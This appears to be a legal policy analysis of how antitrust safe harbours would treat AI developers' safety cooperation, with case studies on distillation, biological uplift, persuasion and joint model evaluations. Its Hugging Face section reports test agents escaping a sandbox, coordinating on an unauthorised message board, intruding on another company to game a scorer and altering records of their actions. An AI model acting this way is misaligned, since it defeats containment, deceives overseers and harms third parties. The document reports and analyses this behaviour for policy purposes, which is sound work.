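Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of copying its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a February 2026 memo to a House committee, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

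The accusers compete with the accused, but Anthropic describes fairly specific evidence. For instance, it matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other companies had seen some of the same activity on their own systems.

The copying is plainly unauthorised access as the bill defines it, but it is less clear whether it has the necessary link to China. Under the first category, the Chinese state must own, control or direct the company, and the copying must pose a significant threat to national security. Anthropic's evidence connects the accounts to companies and their employees, not to officials. DeepSeek apparently used Claude to write politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, which would help the state's censors, but a private company might do that only to comply with Chinese law.

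Developers would have a stronger claim under the vulnerability category, where the access need only be "for the benefit of" a covered nation. They could argue that the Chinese government benefits whenever Chinese models improve. This is the most doubtful point in the case, because by that reasoning almost any successful Chinese company benefits the state. A court might require a more direct benefit, such as the army or security services using the copied model.

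The developers could also argue that copying creates a substantial risk of a weapon. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo that distillation lets foreign developers deliberately strip out security protections, according to ASIS International. He also complained that cheap copies undermine the American market. Developers who included the market complaint in their plan for a joint project would help a plaintiff show that safety was not their exclusive purpose.

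The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model shows how hard it can be to prove both copying and danger. In July 2026, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several AI experts objected to the lack of evidence. A Moonshot employee pointed out that Fable had become public only two weeks before K3 launched. The short gap is a good reason to doubt that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable, but it does not rebut Anthropic's earlier accusation about Claude.

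The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* adds that K3 scored close to the best American models on popular benchmarks, but an independent British test found its cyber capabilities far behind theirs. The Decoder suggests that this gap could be a sign of distillation. If so, the test result is evidence both that Moonshot copied an American model and that the copy is not very dangerous. The first conclusion would help the developers, but the second would weaken their case if they relied on a "significant threat" to national security.

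Companies also may not know at first who is doing the copying. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. If a statute required proof of a foreign link before companies could contact each other, they could not compare the records that might provide that proof. The Schiff–Banks bill mostly avoids this problem because it protects "identifying" and "investigating" a risk, and a model can have the potential to be distilled by China no matter who owns a particular account.

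Anthropic was already sharing technical indicators with other developers in February 2026, without any exemption. The bill would make more difference to joint countermeasures, such as one discussed by Just Security in which developers would at first release new models only to trusted partners. A single company would achieve little by this, because a Chinese developer could copy any comparable American model instead. If all the leading companies agreed to it, they would be restricting output, and the bill could protect them only if they had notified the Justice Department first.

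### The same act by an American company

Elon Musk testified in April 2026 that his company xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). Technically, this may be much the same as what Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies of doing. But no covered nation is involved, so OpenAI and its competitors would have to show that the distillation created a substantial risk of another listed danger.

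That would be difficult because xAI trains large models of its own. Distillation probably adds less to its capabilities than it would to a small company's, and xAI can add its own safeguards. A start-up that published the weights of a distilled copy without safeguards would be a stronger case.

OpenAI might argue instead that xAI's model gives Chinese developers one more American model to copy. A court would probably reject this argument unless xAI's security was unusually poor, because it applies to every capable model an American company sells.

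This result seems right for competition. Three or four established developers who act together against a newer rival are doing what antitrust law is meant to prevent, and each of them can still sue the rival or close its accounts. But nationality is only a rough guide to danger, because a copy without safeguards can help the same criminals whether a company in Beijing or California made it.

The word "unauthorized" could cause trouble in both cases, because the bill does not say who must authorise the access. Courts would probably look to the developer's terms of service, which the developer can rewrite. Because the definition depends on permission rather than ownership, it could cover distillation even if, as some of the experts in Shen argue, distillation is not theft because nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

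### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them in a sandbox as agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the attack. The groups identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and found that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, a week after the attack peaked.

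The known damage was small by comparison. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models. That was an early assessment, but in late August OpenAI still described the private data its agents had obtained as limited.

The investigators concluded that the agents already had the test answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this kind of cheating, so the intrusion could not have improved the agents' scores.

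The case fits the human control category well. The agents escaped their sandbox, organised themselves without permission and altered records of what they had done. The category has no separate test of resulting harm, so the limited nature of the stolen data would not matter.

A plaintiff could argue more strongly that OpenAI's decision, not the AI, had reduced OpenAI's ability to monitor. OpenAI already had software that checks an agent's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

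That argument would probably fail here. The bill lists the forms of human control with "or" between them, so losing any one is enough. The agents also defeated a containment system that OpenAI had tested and believed to be sound. The argument would be stronger against a developer that had given its agents free access to the internet and later claimed they had escaped.

An exemption probably would not have prevented the attack. An internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The bill's wording would have allowed the company to call its competitors then, because the agents' behaviour already showed the potential for a loss of control. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance, so a safe harbour would probably not have led them to warn competitors.

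The exemption might have been more useful after the incident. OpenAI paused some of its training on its own, which antitrust law allows. If it had wanted competitors to pause similar training, the incident would have given it a specific risk to describe in its notice to the Justice Department. Just Security suggests another response, in which companies would agree to let the government evaluate models earlier in development, rather than only just before release.

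### Help with biological weapons

The best laboratory evidence on whether AI helps novices do dangerous biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks with language models or with the internet only. Together, the tasks resemble part of the work of making a virus. In the language model group, 5.2% completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, which is consistent with four people out of 77 and five out of 76.

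The trial cannot show that AI does not "substantially facilitate" a biological weapon, though a plaintiff might use this result to argue so. So few people succeeded that chance could hide a large effect. A rough calculation from those counts suggests that the language model group's true success rate could be anywhere from about a fifth of the internet group's rate to nearly three times that rate. The language model group also did better on four of the five separate tasks. The researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range included no benefit.

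It is unclear whether a court would call 1.4 times "substantial". If the help raised a novice's chance of completing the work from 5% to 7%, two more people would succeed out of every hundred who tried. The bill gives no number and does not specify whether to judge the help by the improvement for one user or by the total across everyone who might use the model.

It also does not specify the user. A model that is little help to a novice, who has to learn to handle a pipette, might save a trained virologist months of planning. Laboratory work is only one part of making and using a weapon, so a trial of laboratory help gives little evidence about how much a model helps with the other parts.

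The most serious limitation is that Hong and colleagues used models available in mid-2025, which developers have since replaced several times. No similar laboratory trial of 2026 models is known. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on problems that people solve at a desk, where novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The two results are compatible because a person can know what to do in a laboratory without being able to do it. In court, though, the developers would cite the desk study and the plaintiff would cite the laboratory trial.

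The developers might not need to win that argument to exchange information. If "potential" includes a possibility that nobody has ruled out, the uncertainty is enough to bring the risk within the weapons category. Testing is also a protected purpose, so developers could jointly pay for a better trial. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to detect a doubling from 6.6%, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. The size of such a trial is a good reason to share its cost, and a disappointing result would not remove the protection.

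An agreed delay would be harder to defend if the companies could point only to a laboratory trial that found no significant benefit, because a court might well doubt that reducing the risk was their exclusive purpose. A new test showing that the particular models gave accurate and unusual help would make their position much stronger.

### The 2025 joint evaluation

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, each relaxed some safeguards so that the other could run its tests. They published the results that August. Between them, the companies looked at about nine kinds of behaviour, which the bill would divide roughly as follows:

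- **Probably covered:** scheming, resistance to being shut down, and the ability to undermine safety tests or human oversight. These concern human control. So does whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user tells it to ignore them.
- **Covered in part:** jailbreaks and willingness to help with misuse. A request for help with a bioweapon falls in the weapons category, but a request for help with ordinary drug crime does not.
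- **Doubtful:** whistleblowing, in which a model reports suspected wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. Its operator has lost some control over what the model does, but perhaps not a substantial amount.
- **Probably not covered:** false outputs, and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with their mistakes.

The false-output tests show why the last group is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's models often declined to answer when they were unsure, while some of OpenAI's answered more often and made more mistakes.

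If the nine subjects counted equally, the two that are clearly excluded would make up about 22% of the project, or 33% with whistleblowing included. Neither share is obviously "insubstantial". A court that treated the whole project as one action could therefore refuse to protect any of it, including the tests of scheming. If it treated each test as a separate action, most would qualify for protection and ordinary antitrust law would apply to the rest. The companies' defence is weakest on this point because the bill does not specify which approach is right.

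In practice they probably did not need one. They tested models that anybody could use, published what they found and made no agreement about future products, so a plaintiff would struggle to show any harm to competition. The risk would be greater if they repeated the tests with unreleased models, because each would learn how accurate its rival's next product was. They could deal with this by putting the false-output tests in a separate project with its own staff and legal review, or by leaving them out.

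### Persuasion

The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results measure people's behaviour directly, which is stronger evidence than a forecast of what a model might do with a pathogen, so AI's ability to persuade is better supported than many of the risks on the bill's list.

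The bill does not mention persuasion, but developers might try to bring it within the definition in three ways. One is to cite the human control category if a model talked its operator out of shutting it down. The study did not test this, though a joint experiment could.

Developers might also argue that persuasion threatens critical infrastructure, but this argument would probably fail. The US government designated election systems as critical infrastructure in 2017, but a model that changes a voter's mind does not disrupt the voting machines or the electoral roll.

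The most promising argument relies on the first category, which covers AI that a covered nation could deploy in a way that significantly threatens national security. Russia could use a highly persuasive model to run thousands of fake accounts during an election. Two developers that found accounts doing this could probably exchange information about them.

It is much less clear whether they could rely on the same category to study persuasion in general. Foreign actors could misuse any persuasive model, so a broad reading would cover a harm the sponsors left out. The exclusive purpose requirement should prevent most of this. An experiment on covert political messages from foreign accounts fits the category, but an experiment that uses charitable donations to measure how persuasive a model is would be hard to describe as protection against Russia.

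There is also a commercial reason for caution about covering persuasion, because charities as well as fraudsters would pay for a model that raised nearly three times as much money. If persuasion were a covered risk, developers could agree to make every model less persuasive, and honest customers would lose something the companies now compete to provide.

### The cases under other thresholds

"A reasonable probability of significant harm" would sort these cases quite differently. It has no list of dangers, so fraud and manipulation would count. Persuasion would probably qualify, since the capability is well documented and criminals have an obvious use for it. Distillation by an American company might also qualify if "harm" included the original developer's lost sales, which would let established developers cooperate to protect their revenue. Cooperation to prevent an attack with a biological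 weapon could be excluded, because nobody can show that such an attack is reasonably probable.

The state laws' threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, applied here without their lists of hazards, works better for the biological case, because only the likelihood of the harm is in dispute, not its severity. But the Hugging Face intrusion fell far short of both figures. To meet the threshold, a developer would have to rely on what stronger agents might do next time, as with the escaped coding agent discussed earlier. OpenAI lends some support to that argument by calling the incident a "warning shot" and saying it expects many other models to reach similar capabilities soon.

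The joint evaluation is hard to classify under either alternative, because researchers often cannot tell how likely or how serious a problem is until they have run the tests.

| Case | Schiff–Banks bill | Reasonable probability of significant harm | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation by Chinese companies | Probably covered; depends on the benefit to the Chinese state | Probably covered if lost sales count; otherwise uncertain | Doubtful without a credible route from the copy to a major attack |
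| Distillation by an American company | Probably not covered | Covered only if lost sales count | Not covered, unless lost sales count as a loss of property and exceed $1 billion |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Covered as a loss of human control | Uncertain for the actual damage; probably covered if future agents count | Not covered for the actual damage; possible if future agents count |
| AI help with a biological weapon | Probably covered for testing and warnings; a delay needs better evidence about the model | Severe enough, but probably not likely enough | Severe enough; depends on evidence that the model gives real help |
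| 2025 joint evaluation | Mostly covered, but false outputs and sycophancy could endanger the whole defence | Mostly not covered before the results are known | Mostly not covered before the results are known |
| Persuasion | Not covered in general; probably covered for foreign influence campaigns | Probably covered | Probably not covered |

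## Could a safe harbour do without a risk threshold?

Some useful cooperation, such as the 2025 joint evaluation, is hard to fit into any definition of risk. Antitrust law can already protect cooperation without requiring a danger, based on what the companies do together, how much of the market they hold, or whether customers benefit.

### A list of research activities

The *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* protects joint ventures that companies form for listed purposes, including experiments, the "systematic study of phenomena or observable facts", prototype testing, and the exchange and analysis of research information. Congress passed the original version in 1984 to encourage joint research and extended it to production in 1993.

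A venture can qualify under the Act whether or not it concerns a danger. All nine kinds of behaviour that OpenAI and Anthropic tested in 2025 would probably count as research, including false outputs and sycophancy. Under the Schiff–Banks bill, the companies could lose their whole defence for testing those two. Two developers could also study biased hiring models or cloned voices, which the bill leaves out. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover joint methods for attacking models to find their weaknesses, and shared benchmarks for model robustness.

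This protection is weaker than an exemption. A court must use the rule of reason, but customers who prove harm to competition can still win damages. Customers who a court found had lost $40 million because of a venture would ordinarily collect $120 million. If the companies had notified the Justice Department and the FTC, the customers would collect $40 million, normally with interest. They could recover their legal fees in either case. The limit on damages also applies to claims under state law.

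The companies have 90 days after signing a written agreement to tell both agencies who they are and what they plan to do. One agency then publishes a short notice that names them and describes the work in general terms, and the rest stays confidential. Nobody has to approve the venture. The notification should take no more than about 30 days to take effect. The limit on damages covers only lawsuits that customers file after that, so companies have a good reason to notify the agencies early.

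Informal cooperation fits the Act badly. As Felstead points out, a joint venture can be "any group of activities", but the Act guarantees the rule of reason only to someone "making or performing a contract". The head of safety who phones a rival about nerve agent instructions has no contract with it. Developers could sign one general contract to exchange safety findings and notify the agencies of it, so that each later call would be performing that contract. They would still have to keep prices, sales and launch plans out of the calls, unless the research reasonably required sharing them.

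The Act does even less for a joint pause. Felstead's carve-out would need to be broader than it sounds, because an agreement to stop work on a model could fall under three exclusions, and Congress would have to amend all of them. The Act does not protect limits on how a member markets or distributes its products, on what it produces outside the venture, or on its "other research and development activities", which would include training its next model.

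Standards bodies get similar protection if they are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. Felstead suggests exploring whether the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme could qualify as one. Qualifying would help the auditor more than the developers, because the definition of a standards body excludes the companies that take part in it.

### Limits on market share

The 2000 guidelines of the U.S. Department of Justice and the FTC, since withdrawn, had two safety zones that depended on the companies' position in the market. One covered groups with no more than 20% of any affected market, and the other covered joint research that had at least three independent rivals. In both cases customers could turn to other companies, so the collaboration was unlikely to do much harm.

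Two developers with market shares of 11% each would exceed the 20% limit on their combined share. Collaborating developers would also have to stay under the limit in every affected market, and a developer with a modest share of all AI services may have a large share of the market for coding assistants. Felstead expects neither zone to help the leading developers.

He may be too pessimistic about the research zone. If two developers studied jailbreaks together, at least three others could probably still do similar research. But if all six members of the Frontier Model Forum took part, SpaceXAI would be the main American rival outside the group, and they would have to count foreign developers such as DeepSeek to reach three. Research on unreleased models would be even harder to fit into the zone, since nobody outside the project could study the same models.

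A bigger problem with a market share limit is that safety cooperation often works best when everyone joins, and each additional company makes the limit harder to meet. If six developers use the same faulty sandbox, for example, a warning should go to all six. The limit keeps out the companies whose cooperation could hurt customers most, but those companies also tend to build the most capable models. Even a tiny group could not have used the 20% zone for an agreed delay, because the zone never covered agreements that were illegal per se.

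### What the 2026 comment letters proposed

When the agencies asked in 2026 what new guidelines should contain, several organisations proposed safe harbours without any risk threshold. ICLE would bring back the 20% market-share limit and add a 25% limit for joint research, modelled on EU rules. Companies that later outgrew the limit would keep their protection for two more years, so that a successful project did not immediately lose it. ICLE mainly argues that this would make the law more predictable. A research venture with a 22% market share may be lawful in both the US and Europe, but only European companies can confirm that quickly.

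ICLE supports market share limits but would not apply them to warnings about cyber threats. Companies of any size could exchange attack signatures and similar technical data, as long as they left out prices, output and other sensitive information. But this exception covers attacks on computers, so it would probably not cover the nerve agent instructions.

Andreessen Horowitz's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a safe harbour that depends on both the type of activity and the size of the companies. The venture capital firm would protect AI evaluation, open standards, and exchanges about cybersecurity and the misuse of models. Its list is in some ways broader than the Schiff–Banks bill's, since it includes signals that help to detect AI impersonation and fraud. But companies with market power in a highly concentrated industry would not qualify, and would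 face the ordinary rule of reason. The firm also thinks exchanges about future prices, output and innovation plans should remain "highly suspect", whoever takes part.

The firm suggests measuring concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the companies' squared market shares. If five developers each had 20% of the market, the index would be 5 × 20² = 2,000, above the 1,800 at which the 2023 merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated. Any two of the five would together hold 40%, so they would probably lose the safe harbour.

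Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, so it would gain from a rule that protects small companies but not their largest rivals. It argues that legal uncertainty hurts start-ups most, and that large companies have often kept collaborating despite it. It cites Microsoft's adoption of a Google standard for connecting AI agents. This is weak evidence about safety work, because adopting a published standard reveals far less than sharing test results from an unreleased model.

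ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) proposes restoring both safety zones, but its test for exchanges of information depends on the information itself. The think tank would presume an exchange lawful if the information is not strategic, is old enough, and combines several companies' data so that nobody can pick out one company's. As a starting point, it would restore the conditions of an older safe harbour for health care data. These required a third party to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute, and none could supply more than 25% of any statistic.

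Those conditions would suit an annual survey of how often people jailbreak AI models. They would exclude almost every urgent warning, because such warnings are new and usually come from one company. Three-month-old data would have been of little use against MiniMax, which allegedly began copying Anthropic's new model within a day. ITIF does want the agencies to go beyond this starting point by protecting more kinds of harmless data.

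Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, considers current market shares a poor guide in industries that change quickly. He would instead protect activities such as safety testing, common categories for reporting incidents, and work to stop criminals from misusing models. This approach suits the leading developers much better than a share limit. Abbott accepts that companies could use safety as a pretext for forming a cartel or excluding rivals, and he would not protect such cases, but someone would still have to detect the pretext.

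The American Antitrust Institute generally favours stronger enforcement, but it too supports continuity. Its *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) urges the agencies to keep the key themes of the 2000 guidelines in any new version and to update them for later cases and economic research.

### Weighing the benefits

European Union law lets companies justify an agreement by its benefits. Article 101(1) of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, and Article 101(3) exempts those that meet four conditions. Hua and Belfield (2021) explain the conditions in *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development*:

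- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- The companies accept only restrictions that are indispensable to achieving it.
- They do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The companies must prove all four conditions of Article 101(3), including how likely and how large each benefit is. Hua and Belfield count safety as a benefit, which must outweigh any harm to consumers from higher prices or lower output. Developers could therefore make an argument that the US Supreme Court refused to consider from the engineers in 1978. The argument would still be hard to use for a pause, because EU law treats limits on output, and payments to rivals to delay their products, as harmful by their nature. Such agreements are difficult to justify under Article 101(3).

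According to Hua and Belfield, EU competition law can apply to agreements that companies make outside the EU if they affect trade within it, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover. The Schiff–Banks bill would give an American developer no protection in Europe if an agreed delay kept a model from European customers.

Under a benefit test, companies and their critics would also have to argue about how likely the harm is, just as they would under a risk threshold. The one-week delay in the earlier example cost customers $23 million and avoided $50 million of expected harm, but the $50 million depended on a 0.1% chance of disaster. If the chance were only 0.04%, the benefit would be $20 million and the delay would fail the test.

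They would also have to argue about whose benefit counts. The benefits that count under EU law are mainly those to consumers of the products concerned, and most victims of a nerve agent would not be a developer's customers. If customers made up a tenth of the people protected, only $5 million of the $50 million might count, much less than the delay would cost them.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority dealt with this problem for climate change in its Green Agreements Guidance of October 2023. If rival delivery companies agree to use only electric vans, they can count the climate benefit to all UK consumers, including those who never order a parcel. Agreements with other environmental aims must still bring enough benefit to the consumers they affect. Companies can discuss a plan informally with the authority beforehand, and it does not expect to fine those who are open about the plan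 and deal with its concerns. Private claimants can still sue. The European Commission has a narrower safe harbour for some sustainability standards, which ICLE says American companies lack.

If a regulator applied the UK approach to AI, all $50 million would count and the one-week delay could be allowed. But the UK authority gave climate change special treatment largely because of the scale of the threat, so even this benefit-based model starts from an official judgement that a risk is grave. Governments also have established ways to measure and price emissions, while nobody has a comparable measure for the loss of human control over AI.

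### Who gets left out

Companies can cooperate on a worthwhile activity and still harm competitors outside the group. Project Glasswing gives more than 40 companies access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and Singh argues that this gives them a head start in securing their software. Google can use Mythos to secure its browser, for example, but companies with competing products cannot use it to secure theirs. The project includes the security company CrowdStrike but not smaller security companies. Singh also finds it unclear how Anthropic decided which companies maintain critical infrastructure. She warns that a court could see the project as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders, which can be illegal per se.

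Anthropic does not appear to have answered this criticism publicly. It could reply that it alone decided whom to supply, and that wider access would have helped the attackers it wanted to stop. The risk of helping attackers would be a good reason to keep Mythos from the general public, but not necessarily from a reputable security company.

A risk threshold would not limit the head start that members gain from early access. A model that can break into every major browser would easily count as a grave danger, and early access becomes more valuable as the danger grows. A condition on access would be more useful. ICLE proposes one that would require shared training data to be available to other companies on equal terms. Sharing unrepaired flaws that widely would be reckless, but a safe harbour could require members to give outsiders the repairs as soon as that was safe. Singh would have the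 Justice Department consider such questions, including how long exclusive access should last, in a business review.

### Combining the designs

| Design | What it handles better than a risk threshold | What it cannot protect |
|---|---|---|
| Listed research activities | Testing before anyone knows how serious a problem is; research on bias, fraud and false outputs | Calls without a contract; pauses |
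| Market share limits | Excluding groups large enough to harm customers | Most cooperation among the leading developers; pauses |
| Type of information | Letting lawyers approve an exchange without judging the danger | Joint action in response to a warning; under ITIF's starting point, the warning itself |
| Benefits to consumers or the public | Comparing safety gains with the cost to customers | Decisions too urgent for a full assessment; in the EU, agreements that mostly benefit people who are not customers |
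| Conditions on access | Reducing harm to competitors outside the group | Anything by itself, since it only limits another form of protection |

Some judgement about risk seems unavoidable for agreed delays. If Congress added "delaying a model" to a list of approved activities, it would protect both a pause over nerve agent risk and a pause that let a slow developer catch up. A market share limit would exclude the developers whose delay mattered most. A benefit test could distinguish the two pauses, but applying it would require estimating the danger.

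A risk threshold is much less necessary for technical exchanges, because limits on what companies may discuss already prevent much of the harm. The 2015 cybersecurity Act, for example, has a very low threshold and a strict list of forbidden subjects. Congress could extend that approach to AI safety research and add a condition on access for projects like Glasswing.

Developers could also rely on two laws at once. Suppose Congress passed the Schiff–Banks bill, and OpenAI and Anthropic repeated their 2025 evaluation with unreleased models under a written contract and notified the agencies of the contract. If they lost the bill's exemption because they tested for false outputs and sycophancy, they could probably still rely on the 1993 Act for the rule of reason and the limit on damages. The 1993 Act would not protect an agreement to hold back a model because of the results.
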